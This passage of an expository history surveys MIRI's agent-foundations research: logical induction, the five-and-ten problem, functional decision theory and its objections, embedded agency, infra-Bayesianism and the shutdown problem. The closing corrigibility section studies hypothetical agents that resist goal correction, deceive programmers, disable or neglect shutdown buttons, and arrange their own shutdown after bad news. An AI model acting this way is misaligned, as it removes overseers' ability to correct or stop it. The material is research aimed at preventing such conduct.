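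The rule raises the price of whatever the trader wants to buy, lowers the price of whatever it wants to sell, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. Because the orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a set of prices that the rule leaves unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only sentences that cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost $0, so it can't profit in any world.

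A version of the liar sentence shows why a trader's orders have to be continuous in the price. Let χ be the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 80 cents". A trader that buys χ below 80 cents and sells it otherwise trades at every price. If it instead orders 10 × (0.8 − *p*) shares at a price of *p* dollars, it buys one share at 70 cents, sells one at 90 and does nothing at 80, so 80 cents is the fixed point.

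The program searches lists of rational prices until it finds one close enough to the fixed point that the trader's orders on day n gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world, so the trader's total gains stay below $1.

To defend against every trader at once, Garrabrant and colleagues merge them into one. Their algorithm goes through all pairs of a program and a polynomial, runs each program for at most the number of steps that the polynomial allows, and treats a program that fails to finish as placing no order. Every polynomial-time trader turns up on this list. Some of them would lose money without limit and drown out the winners, so the algorithm gives each trader a series of budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and shrinks any order that could overspend the budget. The version of trader *k* with a budget of *b* dollars gets a weight of $2^{-k-b}$ in the merged trader, whose total possible loss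 is therefore at most

$$\sum_{k\ge1}\sum_{b\ge1}2^{-k-b}\,b=2\text{ dollars}.$$

If any trader on the list exploited the market, one of its budgeted versions would too. The others could not lose enough to cancel its gains, so the merged trader would also exploit the market. But the algorithm sets each day's prices so that the merged trader never gains more than $1. So no trader on the list exploits the market, and the sequence of prices is a logical inductor that a program can compute.

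### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that they or earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed the algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to efficient Dutch books, and proved that ten others follow. Stated loosely, the main consequences are these:

- The price of each sentence settles down, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability.
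- If sentences are true with some fixed frequency and no efficient method can predict which ones, their prices approach that frequency. For very late digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents, assuming the digits really are hard to predict.
- When exactly one of several sentences must be true, their prices come to add up to $1 before anyone can tell which it is.
- A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute keeps a limiting price strictly between 0 and $1.
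- Conditioning on a new axiom produces a logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms.
- The inductor learns what its own current prices are, and it defers to its later prices.

Each of these properties follows from resistance to trading alone. The argument in each case describes a trader that would get rich if the property failed. For the sentence that the axioms neither prove nor disprove, the trader starts with $1 and buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. If the price fell toward zero, the trader would buy an unlimited number of shares with its dollar. Its possible gains would then have no limit, because no theorem ever rules out that the sentence is true.

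Logical inductors differ from earlier methods most in how quickly they learn to trust theorems. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though no proof covers all inputs at once. For each *n*, the sentence "on input *n* the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is a theorem, because running the program proves it, but the running time may grow enormously with *n*. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that if an efficient program can write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, ..., then the price of φₙ on day *n* approaches $1, however long the proofs are. If the price instead kept dropping below 95 cents, a trader could buy one share on such a day, wait for the source to publish the proof, and collect $1. By repeating this, it would make at least five cents each time, never risk more than a dollar, and profit without limit. The trader can be efficient even when the proofs are long, because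 it only has to write the sentences down and wait. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checks enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start believing the next ones before he can verify them.

The other property worth following in detail bears on the trouble that MIRI had run into with self-modifying agents. Sentences about the inductor's own prices are ordinary arithmetical sentences, so the inductor has prices for them too. On a sequence of liar-like sentences, each stating that its own price on day *n* is below 80 cents, the price on day *n* approaches 80 cents. It comes so close that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side of 80 it will fall on. The inductor also expects its later prices to be better than its current ones. Very roughly,

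$$\mathbb E_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi\ \big|\ \mathbb P_{\text{later}}(\varphi)>p\big)\ \gtrsim\ p,$$

so if the inductor supposes that it will later put φ above 95%, it puts φ at about 95% or more already. The exact theorem replaces the sharp condition "above *p*" with one that fades in gradually around *p*. A sharp boundary would make the statement false, because of sentences such as "I will later give this a probability below one half". Löb's theorem is no obstacle to trust of this probabilistic sort.

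For any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, the price that an inductor based on PA assigns on day *n* to "PA has no proof of a contradiction within *f*(*n*) symbols" approaches $1 as *n* increases. But if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so the price of the general statement "PA is consistent" does not approach $1.

### Limits

Almost every guarantee applies only in the long run. When Garrabrant and colleagues say that the inductor learns something "in a timely manner", they mean that, for any chosen distance, the price stays within that distance of the right value from some day onward, however late that day may be. They also proved that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days, for example if every price is set to zero on day 23. The theorems therefore apply to endless sequences of questions about the digits of π, but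 not to the 87,653rd digit in particular.

The algorithm is also far too slow to be practical. To set prices, it checks each candidate price list against every way of labeling the traded sentences true or false. A hundred sentences have 2¹⁰⁰ labelings, about 10³⁰, and the program may try a great many price lists before one passes. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

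The inductor also makes no choices. It takes in theorems in whatever order they arrive and cannot give a question more thought because a decision depends on it. By Sawin and Demski's result, it must also give up certainty about universal statements that have held in every case. Garrabrant and colleagues were unsure whether it gives sensible answers about impossible suppositions, such as what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. An agent has to ask questions of that kind when it considers actions it will not take.

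### How the idea arose

*History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Garrabrant's chronological account, begins in June 2013 with his first post on LessWrong, when he was thinking about how to combine different probabilities for the same event. By December he had a proposal for weighting complete theories by repeatedly finding sets of sentences whose probabilities should add up to one and shifting those probabilities toward that total. He described it to Demski, whom he knew only as a smart person at his local LessWrong meetup. Demski turned out to be almost the only other person working on the problem, and he already had a better proposal. They gave up on Garrabrant's proposal after noticing that an observation could sometimes drastically lower a probability in a way they thought unreasonable.

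They visited MIRI in August 2014 to talk with Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Christiano. Soon afterward Garrabrant posed a sharper problem, the Benford test. By Benford's law, about 30% of the numbers in many rapidly growing sequences begin with 1. He wanted an algorithm whose probabilities would converge on that frequency for numbers too large to compute, and more generally on the right frequency for any sentences whose truth looked random to a fast enough program. His group failed for about six months. In March 2015 he found a method that passed, but it was ugly, and he soon noticed that the probability it gave a single sentence did not obviously converge.

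He now had one algorithm that did well on sentences that look random and another, Demski's, that was coherent in the limit. He next wanted a single algorithm that did both. Over the following months he defined an intermediate property, and Fallenstein found an algorithm that has it. He joined MIRI full time in December and got a stronger version of the Benford test working in January 2016, using a lemma of Jessica Taylor's.

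In February 2016, while walking to work, Garrabrant noticed that the Benford test and coherence in the limit were special cases of one condition, that a gambler who sees the prices every day and starts with a finite sum cannot win without limit. One type of gambler beats a market that fails the Benford test, and another beats a market that is incoherent in the limit. When he told the MIRI office, Taylor pointed out that continuity could make the construction work, as it does for reflective oracles. The same day, the two of them showed that there is a market no continuous gambler can beat.

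The breakthrough came about ten months after Garrabrant set himself the combined goal and two years and eight months after his first post. He credits himself, Demski, Fallenstein and Taylor with mathematical steps along the way. The first algorithm they found had nearly all the properties that the finished paper proves, and they spent the next six months tidying the theory. For much of that time they were not sure whether they wanted to publish it. On 12 September, MIRI (2016) announced the paper, by Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Soares and Taylor.

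### After 2016

Outside MIRI, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson called the result a major paper in *Stuff That's Happened*. His argument that logical uncertainty requires complexity theory had partly inspired the limit on traders' computing time. The five researchers presented a shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), at a conference on rationality and knowledge.

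Demski drew a philosophical lesson from logical induction in "Radical Probabilism", a 2020 essay. The title is the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's name for the view that a person can revise beliefs rationally without becoming certain of anything. On the standard Bayesian account, beliefs change only when the reasoner learns a fact for certain and conditions on it. A logical inductor's prices move from day to day as the traders do more thinking, and often no single fact explains the change. Demski argued that such changes can be rational. Rationality instead rules out beliefs that someone could predictably profit from over time, as when a reasoner expects to be more confident tomorrow but doesn't raise its confidence today. When MIRI (2020) asked its researchers for the year's highlights, Demski granted that the essay could be read as merely explaining the older result, but he thought it marked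 an important shift in perspective. He was also now arguing that one of MIRI's starting points was too narrow, since in 2015 Soares had held up the perfect Bayesian reasoner as the kind of ideal that a theory should supply.

"A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality" (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer, partly addressed the inductor's inability to act by replacing the traders with programs that give advice. Each day an agent faces a new set of options, and each program recommends one and promises a reward. The agent picks an option and states the reward it expects. It counts as rational if it meets two conditions. First, its stated expectations must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a program keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent must keep trying that program's advice, and may go on ignoring its promises only if the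 rewards from those trials have fallen further and further short of them.

One way to build such an agent is to auction each day's decision among programs. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and keeps the reward, so programs that keep bidding more than they earn run out of money. An agent of this kind learns to value a bet on an unpredictable digit of π at its average payoff, much as a logical inductor would price it. When several such agents play a game many times, however, they can settle on a wide range of outcomes, and the theory doesn't predict which. The guarantees again concern the long run and require the agent to face decisions repeatedly, but an agent deciding whether to build its successor may get only one try.

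Later authors have mostly used logical induction to build more theory. "Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable" describes it as the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty and adapts its market to claims that no observation could settle. In his survey for mathematicians, Levine turns to it where cooperation by proof fails. A FairBot that runs out of time cannot make use of having come close to a proof, whereas a logical inductor's prices would give it a probability that its opponent will cooperate.

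## Choosing actions as part of the world one reasons about

To choose an action, an agent has to compare what would happen under each option. An agent that is part of the world it reasons about can get this comparison badly wrong, even when it is only choosing between two banknotes.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that cares only about money chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent and its world are two short programs that can refer to each other's code. The world program pays out whatever amount the agent takes. The agent searches for a long time for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent takes the $5 it gets *x* dollars, and if it takes the $10 it gets *y* dollars", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

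If the search is long enough, it succeeds and the agent always takes the $5, even though taking the $10 pays $10. Let *P* be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose PA proves *P*. Then the agent's search succeeds, and it takes the $5.
2. In that case the first half of *P* is true. So is the second half, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever comes after it.
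3. So if PA proves *P*, then *P* is true. This follows from the code of the two programs, which PA can check, so PA proves □*P* → *P*.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves *P*.
5. The agent therefore finds a proof and takes the $5.

Two copies of FairBot cooperate for almost the same reason. Here the reasoning costs the agent $5, although everything it proves is true. The statement "If I take the $10, I get $0" is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call a proof of such a statement spurious. Searching longer doesn't help, because it only makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

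A less contrived agent can fail in the same way. The agent in the example takes the $10 only when its search fails, but another agent could look through short proofs first and act on whatever it learns about both options. In this simple world it would take the $10, because the honest proof is very short. If a more convoluted program replaces the world program and pays out exactly the same amounts, the honest proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does, so the agent finds the spurious one first.

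Using probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. The usual way to estimate an action's payoff is to condition on taking it, which means dividing by the probability of taking it. An agent certain that it will take the $5 would have to divide by zero to estimate the payoff of any other action. If the agent is slightly uncertain, it can do the division, but the estimate can still be misleading. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly because it would do so only when damaged. If it goes left for that reason, its choice isn't based on anything it knows about the right path itself.

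*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains that logical inductors have the same problem. An agent could use an inductor's market to estimate the payoff of each action, with contracts that are cancelled if the agent doesn't take that action. A trader with most of the money could price the $5 correctly and the $10 at almost nothing. The agent would then take the $5, which would cancel the contracts on the $10, so the trader would lose nothing and could do the same the next day.

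The obvious remedy is to make the agent try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. If it faces many similar choices, it will eventually learn what the $10 is worth. But it will learn what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which can differ from what happens when it takes the action as a regular policy. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an applicant for a job as a security guard is interviewed by someone who can read its source code. The interviewer might overlook a rare random theft, so the applicant would learn that stealing is worthwhile, even though it wouldn't be hired if stealing were its regular policy.

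The agent lacks a theory of logical counterfactuals, which are statements of what would follow if a fixed program gave an output that it does not give. Demski and Garrabrant thought the example exposed a confusion about what it means to consider an alternative, since it arises when the agent knows everything about its world. They weren't worried that real machines would pass up $10. People seem to manage by imagining only the external consequences. An outside observer can easily say which bill the agent should take, because anyone who describes a decision problem has already separated the agent from its world and left a gap where different agents can go, whereas the agent has to work out for itself where that gap is.

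### Functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) addresses the related question of how an agent should choose if it already knows what depends on its decision. Its main test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take an opaque box alone, or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that one, or left it empty if she expected the agent to take both.

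Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent considers only what its action would cause. The opaque box is already full or empty, and the agent's choice can't change that. If *p* is the probability that it is full, taking it alone is worth 1,000,000*p* dollars on average, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. A CDT agent therefore takes both, and usually gets only $1,000 because the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty.

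Functional decision theory (FDT) tells the agent to treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and to ask which output would turn out best. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, though neither affects the other. An accurate predictor similarly has to work out the function that the agent computes, so an FDT agent that imagines a different decision also imagines a different prediction. Its expected winnings in dollars from taking one box and from taking both are

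$$0.99\times1{,}000{,}000=990{,}000\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.01\times1{,}001{,}000+0.99\times1{,}000=11{,}000.$$

It takes one box and usually becomes rich.

Evidential decision theory (EDT), which tells an agent to pick the action that would be the best news, gives the same answer here. It does worse in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An EDT agent avoids smoking because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion doesn't compute the agent's decision function. The three theories differ in how they evaluate an action *a*:

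$$\begin{aligned}\text{EDT:}&\quad \mathbb E\big(V\mid \text{Act}=a\big)\\ \text{CDT:}&\quad \mathbb E\big(V\mid \mathrm{do}(\text{Act}=a)\big)\\ \text{FDT:}&\quad \mathbb E\big(V\mid \mathrm{do}(\text{FDT}(P,G,x)=a)\big)\end{aligned}$$

*V* is the value of the outcome. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do" operator sets a variable directly and updates only the variables that depend on it. In the last line, *P* is the agent's probabilities, *x* is what it has observed, and *G* is a graph of what depends on what, including dependence on the outputs of mathematical functions.

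The formula takes the graph *G* as given. Yudkowsky and Soares knew of no method for finding it and called this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. CDT also needs a graph, but Pearl had shown how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment. FDT tells an agent how to use logical counterfactuals once somebody has supplied them, so it leaves the five-and-ten problem unsolved.

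The theory reached philosophers mainly through a companion paper by Soares and the decision theorist Ben Levinstein, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020). MIRI announced the first version in March 2017, the two presented it that year at the Formal Epistemology Workshop, and the *Journal of Philosophy* published it in 2020. In the story behind the title, a man meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death had planned to find him all along. A CDT agent wants to flee if it expects to stay in Damascus, and wants to stay if it expects to flee. Yudkowsky and Soares add the option of paying $1 for a truly random coin, which would give the agent a 50% chance of being where Death isn't. A CDT agent turns the coin down, because it chooses as if Death's location didn't depend on its decision and so already expects at least a 50% chance without it.

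### Objections

A philosophy journal rejected Yudkowsky and Soares's own paper, and Schwarz (2018) then published his referee's report on it in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He had recommended another round of major revisions. He thought the theory gave "insane recommendations" in some cases, but said this wasn't his reason for opposing publication of the paper as it stood.

The best-known case of this kind comes from the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking the right one costs $100. The left one is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A predictor, long dead, put the bomb there because she simulated the agent and expected it to take the right box. If she had expected it to take the left box, she would have put nothing in that box. She makes a mistake once in a trillion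 trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

An FDT agent takes the left box and burns. MacAskill objects that an agent who knows the exact outcome of each option should take the better one, and that any plausible theory has to respect this.

Defenders of the theory reply that one should judge a way of deciding by its results over all the cases the problem allows. An agent disposed to go left burns once in 10²⁴ cases and otherwise pays nothing, while one disposed to go right always pays $100. By that measure, going left is better unless the agent would pay more than $10²⁶ to avoid burning. On this view, the agent facing the bomb has a good way of deciding but was very unlucky.

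Neither side can refute the other from premises that both accept, and Schwarz makes this point about a similar case involving blackmail. But MIRI wanted a theory for people who design an agent before it meets its problems, and designers have reason to care about the whole range of cases. Schwarz accepts that the designer's question is sensible, but he would still build a CDT agent that cares about others or has a vengeful streak, because it too would cooperate with its twin and resist blackmailers. He also points out that FDT agents don't always do better. Suppose someone knows that having children would make him miserable, and that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably not exist, so an FDT agent who values existing has the children and is miserable.

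The missing graph is the more damaging objection for MIRI's purposes. FDT requires the agent to suppose that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have. Mathematicians who suppose something false accept whatever follows from it, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Schwarz notes that if FDT agents reasoned this way, taking both boxes would leave the opaque box both empty and full. MacAskill adds that it may be unclear which parts of the world compute the agent's function. He imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of every positive result and omits it from every negative one. Whether it computes the same function as an ordinary calculator depends on what its users take the sign to mean. He calls FDT "a promissory note" until somebody says how to settle such questions.

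Kocurek gives a partial reply in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. Most people don't know what procedure they use to make decisions, so they can suppose that their procedure, whichever it is, recommends taking one box. This supposition could be true, since they might have had a different procedure, and it still leads to one box. Only an agent that is certain which function it computes needs the impossible supposition. Kocurek observes that an artificial agent with access to its own source code may be in that position, and FDT was developed for such agents. For these agents, he suggests treating an impossible supposition as a change in what the words mean, which keeps the probabilities consistent. He grants that this leaves open which reinterpretations are reasonable.

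### Embedded Agency

Demski and Garrabrant redrew the map of the agenda in late 2018, in a series of illustrated posts. They put up the part on decision theory on 31 October, and the article-length version followed in 2019. They sorted the open problems by what goes wrong when an agent is inside its world, and nearly everything from 2014 found a place:

| Heading | Question | Topics from the 2014 agenda |
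| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision theory | How can an agent choose when its choice is itself a fact about the world? | Decision theory |
| Embedded world-models | How can an agent model a world that is bigger than it is? | Realistic world-models, logical uncertainty |
| Robust delegation | How can an agent build a smarter successor that still serves its goals? | Vingean reflection, value learning, corrigibility |
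| Subsystem alignment | How can an agent avoid creating parts that work against it? | None |

The new heading, subsystem alignment, covered the problem of an agent's parts pursuing goals that conflict with its own. An agent that wants to save the world might create a helper whose only goal is to make money, and the helper might then propose profitable plans that wreck the world. An agent can also create such a subsystem by accident, when it searches a large space of possible programs and finds one with goals of its own. MIRI (2019) credited much of its thinking on this problem to work on *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a paper by Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and three others about trained systems that are themselves optimizers.

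Garrabrant has said that he started "Embedded Agency" from what MIRI was already working on, mostly results from 2014 to 2016, and looked for the central reason someone would care about these topics. He thinks he was describing a pattern that had produced the work. He also believes that the text didn't mention AI until late in the editing. Wentworth objected that a search for a general theory would have started from many kinds of agents, including bacteria, and looked for what they have in common. On Garrabrant's account, the fit between the 2014 topics and the 2018 headings is not independent evidence that MIRI had chosen the right problems.

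### Cartesian frames

In October 2020 Garrabrant proposed a way to describe an agent without assuming in advance where it ends and its environment begins. A Cartesian frame over a set *W* of possible worlds has three parts: a set *A* of ways the agent could be, a set *E* of ways the environment could be, and a rule that assigns a world in *W* to every pair. It amounts to a table with a row for each way the agent could be and a column for each way the environment could be. In this one, the agent decides whether to carry an umbrella:

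| | Rain | Sun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always carry | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Never carry | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry only in rain | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry only in sun | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

The frame has no separate input or output channels, and Garrabrant defined observation and control from the table alone. The agent controls whether it carries an umbrella, because one row guarantees an umbrella and another guarantees none. It can observe rain, because for any two rows, some row matches the first when it rains and the second when it doesn't. Without the bottom two rows, the agent could not observe rain.

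It follows that an agent can't both observe and control the same thing. If it could do both with rain, one row would guarantee rain, another would guarantee sun, and a third would match the sunny row if it rains and the rainy row if it doesn't. In any column, that third row would give sun if it gives rain and rain if it gives sun, which is impossible.

Garrabrant's frames also let researchers compare different boundaries around an agent, such as a team and one of its members, within a single set of worlds. They don't help with the five-and-ten problem, because whoever writes the table must already know which world each unchosen row would lead to. Garrabrant, Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild wrote the theory up as a paper in 2021. By then Garrabrant had turned to another idea, and the frames appear to have been developed little further.

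### Finite factored sets

Garrabrant's next proposal, in 2021, was meant to infer what comes before what. A factorization of a finite set of outcomes is a collection of ways to divide the set such that choosing one part from each division always leaves exactly one outcome. Two bits have four possible outcomes, which one can divide by the first bit and by the second, or equally well by the first bit and by whether the bits differ.

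The divisions in a factorization are its factors. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are orthogonal if their histories don't overlap, and one variable comes before another if its history is contained in the other's. Garrabrant proved that two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent under every probability distribution in which the factors are independent, and that the same holds conditionally on a third variable.

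Suppose two bits take the values 00, 01, 10 and 11 with probabilities 1%, 9%, 81% and 9%. The bits are correlated, and from that alone the standard methods for inferring causes can't determine which influences which. But the first bit is 1 in 90% of cases, the bits differ in 90% of cases, and both hold in 81%, which is 90% of 90%. So the first bit is independent of whether the bits differ.

If this independence isn't a coincidence, the history of the first bit doesn't overlap with the history of whether the bits differ. The second bit and whether the bits differ together determine the first bit, so every factor in the first bit's history must also be in at least one of their histories. None of those factors is in the history of whether the bits differ, so they are all in the second bit's history. The first bit therefore comes before the second. Pearl's approach misses this because it starts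 from a fixed list of variables that doesn't include whether the bits differ.

The result derives a notion of time from independence. It applies to coarse and detailed descriptions of the same world together, and handling both was one of the problems under embedded world-models. In 2024 Garrabrant, Matthias Mayer, Magdalena Wache and others extended the approach beyond finite sets and presented it as an alternative to causal graphs. This is the more active of Garrabrant's two formalisms, but it doesn't supply the graph that FDT needs. If the agent is certain to take an action, the action never varies, so statistics can't show what depends on it.

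### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy, a MIRI research associate, and Alex Appel began from a different problem. A Bayesian reasoner loses most of its guarantees when the truth isn't among its hypotheses. One guarantee remains: if it gives a hypothesis an initial weight of 1/1,024, its predictions will be at most 10 bits worse in total than that hypothesis's, whether or not the hypothesis is true. But Demski and Garrabrant note that without the true hypothesis, the reasoner's beliefs can oscillate forever and its estimates of averages can be arbitrarily bad. An agent smaller than its world should expect the truth to be missing from its hypotheses.

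In the theory that Kosoy and Appel published in 2020, a hypothesis can be incomplete. It is a set *K* of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy π whose worst case over the set is best:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mu\in K}\ \mathbb E_{\mu,\pi}[U],$$

where *U* is the agent's utility. For example, a hypothesis might state that every even-numbered bit in a sequence is 0 and leave the odd-numbered bits entirely open. An agent that gets $1 for each correct guess and loses $1 for each wrong one can bet on the even bits and abstain on the rest. It then earns its dollar every other day, however complicated the process behind the odd bits may be.

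Agents that plan for the worst case often regret their plans once they learn something. Kosoy and Appel prevented this by attaching to each distribution a scale factor and a constant that record the value at stake in the possibilities that didn't occur, so the agent can update without abandoning its original plan. If the class of hypotheses is suitable and one of them is true, the agent also learns to do about as well as that hypothesis allows it to guarantee.

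The theory handles Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor by using a hypothesis that leaves the prediction open but gives the agent an infinite reward if the prediction is wrong. The worst case for the agent is then always a correct prediction, so taking one box guarantees $1,000,000 and taking both guarantees only $1,000. The agent takes one box without supposing that its own code gives a different output, but it still needs a hypothesis that links predictions to policies, either built in or learned from experience.

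Kosoy's 2021 extension, infra-Bayesian physicalism, is meant to remove the boundary between agent and world by having hypotheses describe which computations the physical world runs. Awkwardly, such an agent can never prefer that a computation not happen. More recent work has moved toward standard learning theory. Kosoy published on bandit problems with incomplete hypotheses in 2024, and she and Appel proved new bounds on how fast such agents learn in 2025. Of the formalisms that followed "Embedded Agency", infra-Bayesianism comes closest to a theory of an agent that learns and acts, and only a few people work on it.

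### The counterfactual problem now

By the end of 2018, Demski had turned away from treating decisions and learning as separate problems. He told MIRI that he had shifted strongly toward learning-theoretic approaches like Kosoy's. He still thought the difficulty with logical counterfactuals would count heavily against FDT if another theory could avoid it. But he doubted any could, since even an EDT agent has to cope with being able to deduce its own action.

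Some toy models have a complete answer. In one, an agent treats an action as possible if it can't prove, in a given formal system, that it won't take that action. This gives a deterministic program a well-defined set of alternatives. Outside such models, theorists either assume how outcomes depend on actions, as FDT and Cartesian frames do, or have the agent learn this by acting many times. Learning works for choosing between banknotes but not for a decision that comes only once, and it misleads the agent when other agents respond to what it predictably does.

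Garrabrant's progress on logical uncertainty began when he wrote down the Benford test, which an algorithm would either pass or fail. Nobody has found a comparable test for logical counterfactuals that others accept, so a capable newcomer would have to start by inventing one. There are only individual examples, some with an obvious right answer, like the $10 bill, and some disputed, like the bomb.

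## Building an agent that accepts correction

The 2014 agenda's main toy case for corrigibility, a machine with a shutdown button, comes from *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, who was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They counted an agent as corrigible only if it met at least four requirements:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
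- It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers.
- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new agents.

An ordinary goal-maximizer has reasons to violate all four. Suppose an agent maximizes the expected value of a utility function *U*, a numerical score for outcomes. *U* usually ends up higher if the agent keeps running and keeps pursuing *U*. This is true even if the agent learns that its programmers meant to give it another function, because it judges the proposed correction by *U*, which scores it badly. The agent therefore has a reason to resist the change, and perhaps to convince its programmers that no change is necessary.

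Soares and his co-authors rejected two obvious remedies. The first was to penalize deception, which would give the agent a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the programmers' definition of deception missed. They thought nobody should build a machine that runs such a search, even if it finds nothing. The second was to make the agent uncertain about its goal and let it learn from people. But if the programmers defined the goal as the internal satisfaction of all humans, the agent would study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

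"Corrigibility" (2015) narrowed the problem of building an agent that accepts correction to one crude case, in which the agent shuts down when someone presses a button. The goal was a utility function that would make the agent do this without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. The function also had to ensure that any new agents the agent built would obey the button, and otherwise leave the agent to pursue its normal goal.

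### Utility indifference

Their main proposal adapts an idea from Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagined a person sitting with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first sign of betrayal. A capable system could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, but it would have no reason to if it didn't care whether the explosion happened.

Take an agent whose normal work is worth 10 to it and for which shutdown is worth 0. There is a 10% chance that someone will press the button, and disabling the button costs 0.5. Its options are worth

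$$\text{keep the button: }0.9\times10+0.1\times0=9,\qquad\text{disable it: }10-0.5=9.5,$$

so it disables the button. The designers could attach a fixed reward to shutdown, but Soares and colleagues proved that if the reward is too low the agent will pay to prevent the press, and if it is too high the agent will pay to cause it. A reward that is right today can also be wrong tomorrow. If the agent wins a lottery and its work becomes worth 100, a reward of 10 no longer makes up for being off.

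They therefore let the compensation vary with the agent's prospects. For each action *a* it is

$$f(a)=\mathbb E[U_N\mid\text{no press};a]-\mathbb E[U_S\mid\text{press};a],$$

where $U_N$ scores normal operation and $U_S$ scores how well the agent shuts down. In the example, *f* is 10 − 0 = 10. Keeping the button is now worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (0 + 10) = 10, and disabling it is still worth only 9.5, so the agent leaves it alone. In general, such an agent will not pay any cost, however small, to make a press more or less likely.

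Because the agent is compensated so that it gets the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button, it has no incentive to keep the button working. Suppose the agent also runs a crane, and the wire that carries the stop signal to the crane has come loose. Repairing the wire would reduce the agent's utility by 0.01, so the agent gets 9.99 if it repairs the wire and 10 if it doesn't, with or without a press. Adding a heavy penalty to the shutdown utility function $U_S$ for a crane that keeps running doesn't help. If the penalty is 1,000, the compensation rises to 1,010 and the total is still 10. Such an agent would let its shutdown mechanism decay, and would build machines without one, whenever that raised its utility even slightly.

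The compensation also rewards the agent for arranging its own shutdown after bad news. Suppose a coin toss will give the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails, for an expected score of 5. If the agent first builds an arm that presses the button when the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected score without a press is then 10, and the agent receives that amount as compensation after tails as well, so it builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might instead commit itself to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people would press the button.

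Soares and colleagues thought the coin problem might be fixable if the agent reasoned counterfactually, by asking what its action would bring about, instead of conditioning on the button staying unpressed. They thought the neglect of the shutdown mechanism was harder to fix, because it follows from the compensation itself. They could not say how much effort an agent should put into preserving its shutdown behavior. It should not give this absolute priority, since it might then check its button forever. They also could not say what shutting down means for an agent halfway through constructing a building, where stopping the machinery at once might endanger people nearby. They concluded that a solution to the shutdown problem "does not yet exist", and suggested that one might require giving up utility maximization altogether.

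Later work on indifference confirmed this assessment. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Laurent Orseau and Armstrong used the technique in 2016 to build variants of popular learning algorithms that do not learn to prevent interruptions. In *Human Control* (2023), Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proved that utility indifference leaves a person able to shut the agent down if several conditions hold. The main condition is that the agent, while planning as if no shutdown instruction will come, still keeps the person vigilant and able to stop both it and any subagents it has built. An agent that neglects its crane doesn't meet this condition, so the theorem mostly describes what a designer would have to secure by other means.

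### The off-switch game

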